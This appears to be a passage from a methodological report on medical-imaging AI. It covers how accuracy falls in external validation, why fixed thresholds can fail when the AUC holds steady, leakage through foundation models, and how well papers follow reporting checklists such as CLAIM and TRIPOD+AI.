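The best-known count comes from Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They searched PubMed for peer-reviewed papers, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that reported an external test of a deep network for making diagnoses from radiology images. They excluded networks that also used other patient information, which left 83 papers with 86 algorithms.

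Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). Yu and colleagues called a fall of at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, "modest" and a fall of at least 0.10 "substantial". The radiology news site AuntMinnie published a fuller breakdown in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, and its percentages correspond to these counts:

| Change on external data | Algorithms |
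|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 in either direction | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

The median fall was therefore just under 0.05. Chance can't explain the overall pattern, since only about 43 of the 86 results would have fallen if external data were no harder on average. Leakage or picking the best of many versions could also have contributed to the drop by inflating the internal figure. The result would then fall on any new patients, including those at the original hospital. The measured drop combines this effect with the effect of changing hospitals.

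Yu and colleagues found no association between the size of the drop and any characteristic of the studies, including the amount of training data and the number of hospitals that supplied it. The external test sets tended to be much smaller than the development sets, so some of the individual changes were measured imprecisely.

*Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, published by Radiology Business, quotes a warning from Yu and colleagues that algorithms may perform better on external data because the images are unusually easy or contain text that gives away the diagnosis. The largest improvement in their review was on a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples.

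Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning papers from an earlier period, 2015 to 2019, and covered a wider range of tasks, including outlining organs. They could compare internal and external results in 77 papers. Performance fell by 6% on average on external data, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The drop was 10% or less in 60 of the 77 papers. The average mixes measures such as the AUC and the Dice score, so readers can't use it to correct a particular paper's results.

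There is less evidence from recent years. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found only six papers on CT and MRI from January 2022 to June 2025 that met their criteria. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. They conclude that specificity tends to fall more than sensitivity, but their table gives little support for this. Four of the six papers reported both measures, and specificity rose in two of them and fell by one percentage point in a third. The conclusion depends on the fourth, in which the specificity of a network for detecting neck fractures fell from 94% to 70%.

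*Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 77% in internal tests and 73% in external ones. The confidence intervals overlap, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Many of the models used methods simpler than deep learning. Between 2019 and 2026, internal AUCs rose slightly while external AUCs gradually fell.

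A preprint from July 2026, *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization*, reports a larger drop in AUC, with a median of 0.09 across 100 studies of eye photographs, chest X-rays and CT scans. There are good reasons not to rely on it. The team reports that a PubMed search covering ten years returned exactly 100 records, that two other databases added none, and that all 100 were suitable. Yu and colleagues had discarded some papers and still found 83 suitable ones in radiology alone by April 2021. The preprint's abstract also contradicts itself, describing augmentation as the only characteristic to pass a 5% threshold in one analysis and then listing two others at about 23% and 15%. The team had not released its code.

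These reviews can include only studies that published an external test, and those studies may not be representative. A team whose network failed on outside data may have left the result out, and Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many of the reported drops were small. Teams that arrange an external test may also take more care with their internal one. The typical drop among all published networks could therefore be larger than the drop found in these reviews, although nobody can measure it from the papers.

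### How many studies include an external test

External tests are still uncommon in much of the field. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) covers 127 studies, published from 2015 to 2025, of mouth photographs. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* covers close-up photographs of a common skin cancer, and *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* covers a three-dimensional form of mammography. The table also includes the 2025 Alzheimer's review mentioned earlier, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, and the surgical papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference that Reinke and colleagues examined.

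| Subject | Studies | Share with an external test |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 15 | 7% |
| Oral cancer photographs | 127 | 8.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 44 | 15.9% |
| Surgical AI | 46 | 19.6% tested on data from a different distribution; 26.1% unclear |
| Breast tomosynthesis | 13 | 61.5% |

The reviewers used different definitions, so small differences between the rows mean little. "A different distribution", for example, can mean a new type of operation at the same hospital. External tests can be common in a particular field, as in the breast studies, where eight of the 13 had one. Only one of those eight also reported internal results, so we can't tell from the others how much performance changed between internal and external data.

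The oral-cancer figure comes from 11 studies, and some of their tests were weak. Six used data from another institution in the same country, four from another country, and five used public images or images collected from the internet. Some studies did more than one of these. None of the 127 studies tested a network prospectively. Twenty-seven relied on the same public set of 131 photographs, and only one of those 27 included an external test. A single reviewer selected all the studies, so the counts may contain errors.

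The reviewers sorted the 44 studies in the Alzheimer's review by risk of data leakage. None of the six high-risk studies had an external test, though they most needed one. Five of the 27 low-risk studies and two of the 11 moderate-risk studies had one, for a total of seven.

Some papers do not even make clear whether they kept an untouched test set of any kind. Reinke and colleagues found this problem in 37% of the 2023 surgical papers. In a simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 conference, done by one person, the share was 74%.

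### Why a threshold can fail when the AUC holds

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network gives two diseased patients scores of 0.80 and 0.70, and three healthy patients 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.60, it classifies all five correctly. At another hospital, a camera that produces brighter images raises every score by 0.15. The diseased patients still score higher than the healthy ones, so the AUC is still 1, but the first healthy patient now scores 0.65 and is wrongly classified as diseased.

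G-RISK shows this on real data. For each dataset, Hemelings and colleagues looked for the threshold that made sensitivity and specificity about equal. They then tried a fixed threshold of 0.70 on nearly all the datasets. The table gives six examples.

| Dataset | Share with glaucoma | AUC | Balancing threshold | Specificity at 0.70 | Sensitivity at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg Health Study (general population) | 1.1% | 0.984 | 0.70 | 94% | 94% |
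| AIROGS (people with diabetes) | 3.1% | 0.963 | 0.74 | 85% | 94% |
| ODIR (several eye diseases) | 4.7% | 0.917 | 0.75 | 74% | 89% |
| REFUGE1 | 10.0% | 0.952 | 0.58 | 99% | 77% |
| ORIGA | 25.9% | 0.854 | 0.66 | 86% | 68% |
| LAG | 35.3% | 0.926 | 0.62 | 95% | 74% |

In the ODIR and LAG rows, the AUCs differ by less than 0.01, but with the same threshold the network would raise false alarms for 26% of healthy eyes in ODIR and 5% in LAG. It would also miss 11% of glaucoma cases in ODIR and 26% in LAG. Reporting only the AUCs would suggest that the network behaved the same way on both datasets.

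Hemelings and colleagues found that the balancing threshold was higher in datasets that included other eye diseases, probably because some of those diseases raise the score. The threshold also rose when they counted suspected glaucoma as healthy.

A fall in specificity is especially costly when the disease is rare. The share of alarms that are correct is

*Se* × *p* / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)),

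where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *p* is prevalence. Suppose 5% of 10,000 people have glaucoma and the network detects 90% of them.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| People with glaucoma flagged | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Healthy people flagged | 475 of 9,500 | 1,900 of 9,500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 49% | 19% |

The eye clinic would have to examine 2,350 people instead of 925 to find the same 450 cases. The specificity of the Faridpur glaucoma system described earlier fell even more on outside photographs.

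A threshold can also fail without a general rise in scores, which would normally increase sensitivity as well. In the neck-fracture study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, specificity fell by 24 points to 70%, while sensitivity hardly changed (85% and 86%). The outside patients were older, and the reviewers suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may have caused the network's errors. If so, a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more fractures. The outside test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 95% interval for its specificity is about 56% to 81%.

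Thresholds can also become outdated at a single hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, a model that uses patient records to predict deaths after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, but it increasingly overestimated the death rate. It predicted 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% by the end, when the actual rate was 2.8%. A rule such as "discuss alternatives if the risk exceeds 5%" would therefore have applied to far too many patients.

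A paper should therefore state the threshold, explain how the team chose it, and give sensitivity and specificity at that threshold on the outside data. If the team picks a new threshold using the outside test results, it is tuning on its test set. For example, G-RISK's headline sensitivities of 87.3% and 90.3% in two population studies used thresholds of 0.73 and 0.72, which were chosen from the same data to give exactly 95% specificity. This made little difference, since the fixed threshold of 0.70 gave similar results in both studies. The difference would be much larger for REFUGE1 or ODIR.

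Resetting the threshold for a new hospital is legitimate if the team sets it on one group of local patients and tests it on another. Setting it to achieve a chosen specificity requires only patients without the disease, who are usually plentiful. The team still needs patients with the disease to find out how many cases the new threshold would miss.

### Outside data that influenced development

An external dataset is no longer independent if a team uses it to choose the model, even if none of its images are used for training. The team might stop training at the epoch that scores best on the outside hospital's data, or try several networks on that data and publish the best one. The images then serve as a tuning set, which inflates the reported performance just as tuning on an internal test set would.

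Harmonisation, a preprocessing step that makes scans from different machines look more alike, can have a similar effect. Some methods first have to learn what each machine's scans look like. Chen and colleagues say that teams should fit such methods without using test data, then evaluate them on scans from hospitals that weren't used for fitting. If a team also fits the method to the outside hospital's scans, the result shows how the network performs after an adjustment to that hospital. This may be a sensible way to install the software, but it doesn't show how the network would perform at a hospital that supplied no scans in advance.

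Foundation models make it harder to know what counts as outside data. A foundation model is a large network trained on a huge, varied collection of data so that other teams can adapt it to their own tasks with relatively few images. Suppose a team adapts one using scans from its own hospital and tests it on a well-known public dataset. The team has never used that dataset, but the model's developers may have included it in the original training, called pretraining.

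Reinke and colleagues warn that leakage is becoming more serious as researchers adopt general models trained on unknown groups of patients, because nobody can keep test data separate from training data they can't identify. They did not measure how much this inflates results. In the pathology audit described earlier, the gap was 3 to 8 points, but that model had learned from text as well as images. Pretraining on images alone may leak less than pretraining on images and diagnoses together.

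A team can reduce the uncertainty by naming the exact version of the foundation model and listing its known training datasets. If the full list is public, the team can check those datasets for patients and images that also appear in the test set. Otherwise, the safest test uses unpublished scans or scans taken after pretraining ended. Scans from another country may still have been in the training data if they have been online for years.

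### What an external test can prove

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever fully validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They call a single external test "only a snapshot". Results tabulated in the review *Artificial intelligence in glaucoma* support this view. One network that detects glaucoma on three-dimensional OCT scans had an AUC of 0.94 in India, 0.87 in Nepal and 0.80 in Hong Kong, so a single external test could have given very different impressions of its performance depending on the location.

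Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require every paper on a new model to include an external validation, since this may encourage teams to report one favourable result. They cite a model that predicted COVID-19 deaths from patient records and was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the expected range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. If a team tested such a model at three hospitals and published only the best result, the published AUC would average about 0.82, even with very large test sets.

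Testing at several hospitals and publishing every result avoids this problem. A team with data from five hospitals can run a cross-validation in which each hospital is one fold. The spread of the five results is as informative as their average, but teams seldom report it. In 31 of the 89 cancer studies that Whittle, Legha and colleagues reviewed, the validation data came in clusters such as hospitals, but none examined how performance differed between clusters.

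Some researchers would go further and stop treating external validation as the main test. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose "recurring local validation", in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. They recommend testing first on past records or in silent mode, and adjusting the model to local data if necessary. They also doubt that a model should be expected to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients and care differ so much. Futoma, Simons and colleagues, in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, similarly argue that demanding very broad generalisability can lead people to overlook models that would be useful in one place.

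Further training on local images can improve a network's accuracy on outside data. *Widen the Applicability of a Convolutional Neural-Network-Assisted Glaucoma Detection Algorithm* describes a network trained on 944 eye photographs from one centre. Its accuracy was 95.6% on that centre's images but only 52.5% to 80.0% on three outside datasets. After further training on images from each outside dataset, accuracy there was 87.5% to 92.5%. However, each adjusted network is a new network, and these later figures are internal results because its further training and testing used images from the same dataset.

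The case for testing models only locally is stronger for some models than for others. Youssef and colleagues are most concerned about models that use information on how a hospital operates, such as those that predict readmissions. A fracture looks much the same in any country, so we can more reasonably expect an image network to work in many places, provided it has learned to recognise fractures rather than scanners. External tests are a good way to find out which it has learned. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) defend these tests, together with robustness checks, as a way to estimate performance across varied settings.

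Local tests also need enough patients. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% with an interval 0.1 wide takes 139 patients with the disease, by the calculation in the previous section. At a prevalence of 5%, a hospital would need about 2,780 people for each test. A small hospital may never collect that many, so it would have to rely partly on results from elsewhere.

The two positions overlap. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend that a hospital test a model locally before adopting it and monitor it afterward, and Youssef and colleagues describe their proposal as a better use of the idea behind external validation. A hospital choosing between products needs evidence from other places to decide which ones are worth testing locally. Readers of a paper on a new network usually have no local test results yet, so an external test is the best available check on whether the published accuracy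 depends on one hospital's data.

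## Using reporting guidelines, and how well papers follow them

Published checklists already include many of the details that were missing from papers in earlier sections, such as the level of the split and the reason for the number of patients. Teams can use these checklists to plan and write up their studies, and reviewers can use them to count how many of the details each published paper gives. Radiology journals recommend CLAIM more often than any other AI guideline, and these counts suggest that a typical paper omits about a third of CLAIM's items.

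### Which guideline fits which study

| Study | Guideline |
|---|---|
| A team trains a network to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays | CLAIM |
| A team combines eye photographs with age and blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke within five years | TRIPOD+AI |
| A hospital compares the diagnoses of finished AI software with biopsy results | STARD-AI |
| A team trains a network to outline the prostate on MRI | RIDGE, alongside CLAIM |

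Mongan, Moy and Kahn published the first version of CLAIM in March 2020. It had 42 items and drew on STARD, an older guideline for studies of diagnostic tests. Tejani and colleagues updated it in 2024, after 72 doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians completed two rounds of surveys on what it should contain. The new version has 44 items, including a new one on how the scanner took the images, and drops one that asked for formal definitions of the data. The numbering also changed, so the item on the level at which the data are split went from 21 to 20. The update does not cover radiomics, which has its own guideline, CLEAR.

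TRIPOD+AI applies to models that estimate a person's chance of having a condition now or developing one later, whether or not the models use images. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, some with several parts, and replaces a 2015 version written mainly for simpler statistical models. A network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from an X-ray falls under both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI.

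STARD-AI, published in 2025, adapts STARD to AI-based tests. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a 2026 review of AI checklists, notes that STARD-AI lacks detailed instructions for authors and that the added AI items make it longer, which may discourage people from using it. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network*, a review from April 2026, still describes STARD-AI as in preparation.

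Other guidelines, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials and DECIDE-AI for early use in clinics, cover later stages of research. There are now so many guidelines that *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases to identify and compare them. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide from September 2026, warns researchers not to treat the guidelines as interchangeable, because they serve different purposes.

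### What the guidelines require

Three of the four guidelines in the first table suit studies that build a new network. These three differ considerably in how they cover the faults described in this report. Numbers in brackets are item numbers.

| Detail | CLAIM (2024) | TRIPOD+AI | RIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Name the sources and describe how well the data match the intended patients (7); give the imaging protocol (13) | Describe the sources of the development and test data separately (5a), with dates (5b) and the number and location of centres (6a) | Give the type of scan, the protocol and whether the images date from before or after treatment (M-3) |
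| Level of split | State the level, which should generally be the patient or higher (20) | State whether the team divided the data and how it used them (12a); no item on the level | State the level (M-22); keep each patient's data in one set (M-23) |
| Augmentation | Give the types and ranges of the alterations (25) | No item on augmentation, but one on methods of balancing the classes (13) | Describe the alterations in enough detail to repeat them (M-15); augment (M-25) and oversample (M-24) only after the split |
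| Sample size | Give the size of the test set and explain how the team chose it (21) | Explain and justify the size of both the development and test data (10) | Give the number of patients and the size of each set (M-4) |
| External testing | Describe it, or note and justify its absence (33) | Identify differences between the development and test data (16); no item requires an external test | State whether testing was internal, external or both (M-21); give external results if possible and explain any significant difference (R-6) |

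A paper can meet CLAIM's reporting requirements while describing a faulty study. Suppose a team rotates and flips all its images, splits the enlarged collection at random by image and reports 98% accuracy. If the paper states the range of the rotations and that the split was by image, it gives the details required by items 20 and 25. The reported accuracy is still inflated. Readers who know CLAIM's advice to split by patient could see that splitting by image is one reason. They might not learn that the team also augmented the images before splitting them, because item 25 does not require papers to report the order of these steps.

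The same study would fail two of *RIDGE*'s items outright, because they require keeping each patient's data in one set and augmenting only after the split. RIDGE is therefore partly a guide to doing a study properly, as well as to describing it. Its general use is limited because its developers designed it for segmentation and have evaluated it mainly on radiology.

TRIPOD+AI covers leakage the least of the three guidelines. Its glossary defines test data as having no participants in common with the training data, but a team that only fills in the checklist could miss this. Its sample-size requirement is the strictest of the three, since researchers have to justify the amounts of data used to build and to test the model.

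RIDGE applied its guidelines to 19 published segmentation papers and found that most lacked one or more critical details about their methods. Many did not make clear whether the team had oversampled only after splitting the data, or whether the test images had influenced preprocessing or training. RIDGE cautions that a missing statement is not evidence of a mistake, so these papers' results were not necessarily inflated.

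### The umbrella review of CLAIM

The largest study of how well papers follow CLAIM is an umbrella review, meaning a review of other reviews. Koçak, Köse and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, looked for reviews that had applied the 2020 checklist to published studies. They combined the averages from 33 reviews, which contained 1,458 assessments of studies. They also analysed item-by-item data on 421 different papers from 1997 to 2024, using 15 reviews that had published a completed checklist for every paper.

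They calculated each paper's CLAIM score, which is the number of the 42 items that it reports, and its CLAIM compliance, which is the percentage of applicable items that it reports. If a paper reports 26 items and four of the 42 do not apply to it, its score is 26 and its compliance is 26/38, or 68%.

| | Reviews | Papers or assessments | Median score | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of whole reviews, scores | 26 | 874 | 26 | – |
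| Averages of whole reviews, compliance | 18 | 993 | – | 66% |
| Individual papers | 15 | 421 | 26 | 68% |

Half of the 421 papers had compliance between 59% and 75%, and a tenth fell below 50%. Average compliance in the separate reviews ranged much more widely, from 41% to 81%. Some of that range reflects real differences between subject areas, but the reviewers also applied the checklist differently.

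The 68% may be slightly too high. Some reviews had divided CLAIM's items into parts, and Koçak and colleagues counted an item as reported if a paper gave at least half of the parts. A paper that named its alterations but not their ranges could therefore get full credit for that item.

Eleven items were missing from at least half of the papers to which they applied:

| Missing item | What readers cannot judge without it |
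|---|---|
| Sample size and how the team chose it | Whether the team planned the test or used whatever data it had |
| Characteristics of the patients in each set | Whether the test patients were younger, healthier or easier to diagnose |
| Flow of patients, with exclusions | Whether the team left out difficult scans |
| Handling of missing data | Whether patients with incomplete records dropped out |
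| Measures of statistical uncertainty | How far chance could have moved the results |
| Diagnostic accuracy and its precision | How many cases the network misses, and how exact that estimate is |
| Analysis of the network's mistakes | Whether it fails on a particular kind of patient |
| Methods for explaining the network's output, and how the team checked them | Whether the network relies on signs of disease |
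| Study registration | Whether the team changed its aims after seeing the results |
| Access to the full protocol | The same, in more detail |
| Method of removing patients' identities | Whether the team protected privacy |

A team can fix some of these omissions in minutes, for example by adding a sentence on how it removed names from the scans or, if the records exist, a table of patients' ages and sexes. But a team that did not plan the number of patients or register the study at the start can only admit this afterwards.

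Papers in journals from the top quarter by impact factor tended to comply more closely, and among the ten journals with the most papers, *Radiology* had the highest median compliance. Compliance did not differ significantly between journal articles, conference papers and preprints.

### When the level of the split does not count

Koçak and colleagues found that assessors had marked the level of the split "not applicable" for at least half of the papers, so its absence from the list of eleven doesn't show that most papers report it. These marks are surprising, because any study that divides its images into training and test sets has to divide them at some level.

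An assessor can legitimately mark the item "not applicable" when, for example, a study only tests finished software and so has no training set of its own. Some assessors may have thought the item didn't matter when each patient had one image, or may have used "not applicable" when a paper didn't mention the subject. Koçak and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but they point out that the 2020 checklist had no standard boxes to tick, so reviewers had to decide for themselves how to treat items that seemed not to apply. Only 18 of the 33 reviews took applicability into account.

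Failing to report the level of the split lowers a paper's percentage only slightly. For example, a paper that omits it but reports 26 of the 42 items still scores 62%.

| How assessors treat the missing item | Calculation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Not reported | 26/42 | 61.9% |
| Not applicable | 26/41 | 63.4% |
| Not applicable, along with two other missing items | 26/39 | 66.7% |

The paper gains 1.5 points for an omission that could hide an accuracy inflated by 30 points or more. With three such items, it gains almost 5 points.

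The effect on the item's own statistics is much larger. If 25 of 100 papers state the level of the split, 15 do not, and 60 are marked "not applicable", the item's compliance is 25/40, or 62.5%. That keeps it off a list of items missing from most papers, even though only 25 of the 100 papers give the information. In the real data, at most half of the 421 papers can have received credit for stating the level, because the item did not count for the rest.

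This makes the umbrella review a poor guide to how often papers describe their split. The smaller reviews cited earlier, which checked specifically for leakage, are more informative. Koçak and colleagues have made their dataset public, so another team could check how many of the papers marked "not applicable" really had no split to describe.

The 2024 version of CLAIM should reduce the problem. Researchers can mark each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and the checklist encourages them to explain any "no" or "not applicable". A team that trained a network would find it hard to justify marking "not applicable" for the level at which it split its data, such as by patient or by image.

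### Whether CLAIM improved reporting

Compliance was higher in papers published after CLAIM appeared than in earlier ones (*P* = 0.004), and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The evidence doesn't establish that CLAIM caused the increase.

The rise appeared only in compliance. The CLAIM score, which counts the items reported, did not differ significantly between the two periods (*P* = 0.153), although a real improvement in reporting should raise both measures. Compliance can rise without any paper becoming more informative if assessors mark more items as not applicable. A paper that reports 26 of 40 applicable items has a compliance of 65%, and one that reports 26 of 38 has 68%. The data don't show that this happened, and the score may have risen by an amount too small to detect.

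The timing also makes it less likely that CLAIM changed how researchers write. If it had, compliance should have kept rising as more of them learned about it, but neither measure had a significant trend after 2020. The correlation between compliance and year of publication was only −0.06. A single jump in 2020 is possible, but many papers from that year must have been finished before their authors could have read the checklist.

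Other things also changed between the two periods. The earlier papers go back to 1997, when medical AI was a different field, and sharing code and data has since become more common. The papers also came from 15 reviews on different subjects, each with its own assessors, so the older papers could look worse just because a stricter team assessed more of them. *Reporting checklists* (2026), a commentary published with the umbrella review, suggests that reporting improved because researchers became more familiar with standard practice, which could have happened without CLAIM.

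A comparison group would help separate these explanations. Suppose average compliance rose from 60% to 70% in journals that began requiring CLAIM in 2021, and from 60% to 67% in similar journals that didn't require it. Only 3 of the 10 points could then be an effect of the requirement. Koçak and colleagues had no comparison group, and they say that measuring CLAIM's true impact will take more time and data.

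Trends in individual reporting items were mixed. Over the whole period, papers became more likely to report how they chose their sample size, the level at which they split their data and the flow of patients through the study, but less likely to report how closely the people labelling the images agreed with each other. Reporting of preprocessing declined after 2020, although other teams need those details to rebuild a model. These correlations were all weak to moderate.

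### Audits of single subjects

Reviews of single topics show the same gaps in more detail. In 2021, O'Shea and others reviewed 186 studies that used deep learning to diagnose cancer on scans, and found a median compliance of 40%. In 2023, *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* covered 138 papers published between 2018 and 2021 on glioma, a type of brain tumour. In 2025, *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* covered 325 studies.

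The two most recent reviews are from the summer of 2026. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* (Salama, Godinich and colleagues, 2026) assessed 34 imaging studies, most of which outlined parts of the heart so that doctors could limit the radiation reaching it. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (Fanelli, Tisci and colleagues, 2026) assessed ten studies of bone loss around dental implants.

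| Review | Papers | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Shea and others (2021) | 186 | 40% compliance (median) |
| Glioma review (2023) | 138 | 20 of 42 items |
| Bone and soft-tissue tumour review (2025) | 325 | 19.8 of 38 points for the methods section |
| Salama and colleagues (2026) | 34 | 71% compliance (mean) |
| Fanelli and colleagues (2026) | 10 | 73.3% compliance (mean) |

The rise in the figures down the table is weak evidence that the field has improved, because the subjects, assessors and denominators differ. The glioma figure, for example, is out of all 42 items, so any item that did not apply would have lowered it. The bone-tumour review provides somewhat better evidence of improvement, because one team assessed all 325 papers and found that scores tended to rise with the year of publication.

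In that review, papers earned 98% of the available points for their titles and abstracts and 70% for their introductions, but only about half for their methods. An overall average can hide this gap because high scores on easy items offset low scores on important ones.

The same is true of the 2026 reviews. All or nearly all of the studies that Salama and colleagues assessed described their aims and data sources, but only seven of the 34 explained how they had handled missing data, and only six reported how closely their human experts agreed. In the dental review, compliance ranged from 67.5% to 82.5%, yet none of the ten studies had an external test or gave the characteristics of the patients in each set, and only one justified its sample size.

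### When researchers fill in the checklist themselves

In all of these reviews, outsiders assessed how well papers followed the guidelines. Koçak, Keleş and Akinci D'Antonoli looked at papers that cited CLAIM to see whether researchers who say they used the checklist really did. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises the results.

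Of 118 eligible papers, 12 (10%) supplied a completed CLAIM checklist. Another 70 (59%) mentioned following CLAIM in some way but did not supply a checklist. The share supplying one is probably lower across AI imaging research as a whole, because these papers all came from researchers who knew of CLAIM.

The completed checklists also contained mistakes. When the researchers compared the checklist claims with the papers item by item, between 57% and 93% of the claims were correct, with an average of 81%. At that average, a team that ticked all 42 boxes would have ticked about eight incorrectly.

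A team can honestly mark a checklist item as reported when the paper omits it. Someone who has worked on a study for two years may believe that the paper gives the learning rate because everyone in the laboratory knows it. Page numbers in the checklist make such mistakes easier to catch, since a peer reviewer can turn to the page and check. Both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI recommend including page numbers.

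### Criticisms of checklists

Koçak and colleagues collected ten criticisms of CLAIM from the reviews they studied. The most common was that some items do not suit every type of study. The 2024 version addresses this with a "not applicable" box. Another frequent criticism was that assessors disagree about whether a paper has reported an item well enough. For example, one assessor may accept the statement that a team "applied standard augmentation", while another may want the angles of rotation.

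Few reviews have measured how much assessors disagree. In 28 of the 33 reviews, more than one person applied the checklist, but only three of those 28 included a reliability analysis. Two of the three reported intraclass correlations between assessors above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

If those values describe total scores, they could be high even when readers disagree about individual items. For example, if one reader credits a paper with items 1 to 30 and another credits it with items 7 to 36, both score it 30 out of 42 but disagree about 12 items. One of the two reviews, on knee imaging, also measured agreement on single items and found that it varied. Totals may therefore be fairly reliable, while claims about particular items, such as the level of the split, are less so.

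A further criticism is that every item counts equally. A paper that omits the level at which it split its data loses as much as one that omits its funding source, though the first omission could hide a far more serious problem. In the dental review, the study with the highest compliance (33 of 40 applicable items) had no external test. Koçak and colleagues suggest that experts could vote on a weight for each item, as experts did for METRICS, a scoring tool for radiomics.

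Tejani and colleagues say that CLAIM was never meant to produce a score, which would mean the problem lies with reviewers who add up the items. The ovarian cancer review instead calls for a scoring system in CLAIM so that reviewers can use it to assess bias. Weighting the items would make the total a more meaningful measure of reporting, but it still wouldn't measure bias, because a paper that openly describes a leak deserves full marks for that item, however large the weight.

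### Good reporting is not the same as a good study

Reviewers often treat compliance as a measure of quality. *Tasks for artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, a 2022 review, calls the compliance percentage an "objective assessment" and suggests using it as a marker of a paper's rigour. Fanelli and colleagues describe their CLAIM results as a "methodological quality appraisal". Even the 2026 review of AI checklists lists PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging risk of bias, as a reporting guideline.

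Salama and colleagues used both kinds of tool on the same studies, and the results were very different.

| Type of study | Studies | Mean adherence to guideline | Share at high risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 34 | 71% (CLAIM) | 82% |
| Prediction of heart damage | 31 | 79% (TRIPOD+AI) | 97% |

The prediction studies were better reported but had a higher risk of bias. The two groups had different guidelines and risk-of-bias tools, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The rule for imaging studies was also strict, since one unfavourable answer could put a whole area of a study at high risk. But a reader who saw only the adherence figures would have thought most of this research was fairly sound.

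Reporting and quality may still be related. *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, a 2024 review, used MI-CLAIM, a separate checklist with a similar name. Studies at low risk of bias reported 84% of its items, compared with 63% for studies at high risk. Careful teams may design and describe their studies better. The way bias is assessed also creates part of the link, because an assessor who can't find out how a team selected its patients is less likely to rate that part of the study as low risk.

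The percentage is therefore useful mainly as a measure of whether readers have the information to judge the study for themselves. When it is low, they often can't, however good the work is. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality and refer readers to PROBAST for that.

### What journals can do

Journals could require a completed checklist with every submission. According to Koçak and colleagues, research on editorial policies has found that radiology and nuclear medicine journals rarely require one for AI guidelines, though some recommend the guidelines.

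There is little evidence on how much requiring a reporting guideline would help. *Reporting checklists* states that mandatory guidelines have improved the quality of studies, but cites a 2019 paper on radiology authors and reviewers that predates CLAIM. The commentary also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether reporting improves when a journal endorses CLAIM or another AI guideline. Koçak and colleagues cite long-term studies of STARD, which found slow but significant improvements in reporting.

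The higher compliance in leading journals is weak evidence that requiring guidelines improves reporting. These journals may enforce guidelines more strictly, but they also attract experienced teams and reject more papers, either of which could also raise compliance. Journals would probably achieve little by asking for checklists without reading them, since about a fifth of the claims in the completed checklists were incorrect. Koçak and colleagues therefore recommend that journals audit the checklists they receive.

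Publishing the completed checklist with the paper would let readers do some of this auditing and help researchers study the effect of the policy. Few journals publish the checklists or the peer reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether editors used a guideline.

*Reporting checklists* argues that researchers should use CLAIM to plan studies, not only to grade papers after publication. A team that reads the items on sample size and external testing before collecting scans can still act on them. By the time a peer reviewer points out that the test set had only 30 patients, the team may be unable to get more.

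### Automated checking

Checking 44 items by hand is slow, and Koçak and colleagues and the commentary both suggest that language models could help. A model could read a manuscript before submission, list the items it could not find, and quote the supporting passage for each item it found. It would apply the same instructions to every paper, which might reduce the disagreements that occur between human assessors.

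Neither publication reports a test of this idea on CLAIM. Koçak and colleagues mention that other researchers have used language models to apply a quality score in radiomics. Koçak's team used one for a more limited task, searching the reviews for criticisms of CLAIM that the team had missed, and two readers checked everything it found. Sounack and colleagues found errors in their language model's assessments of code, which shows why such checks are necessary.

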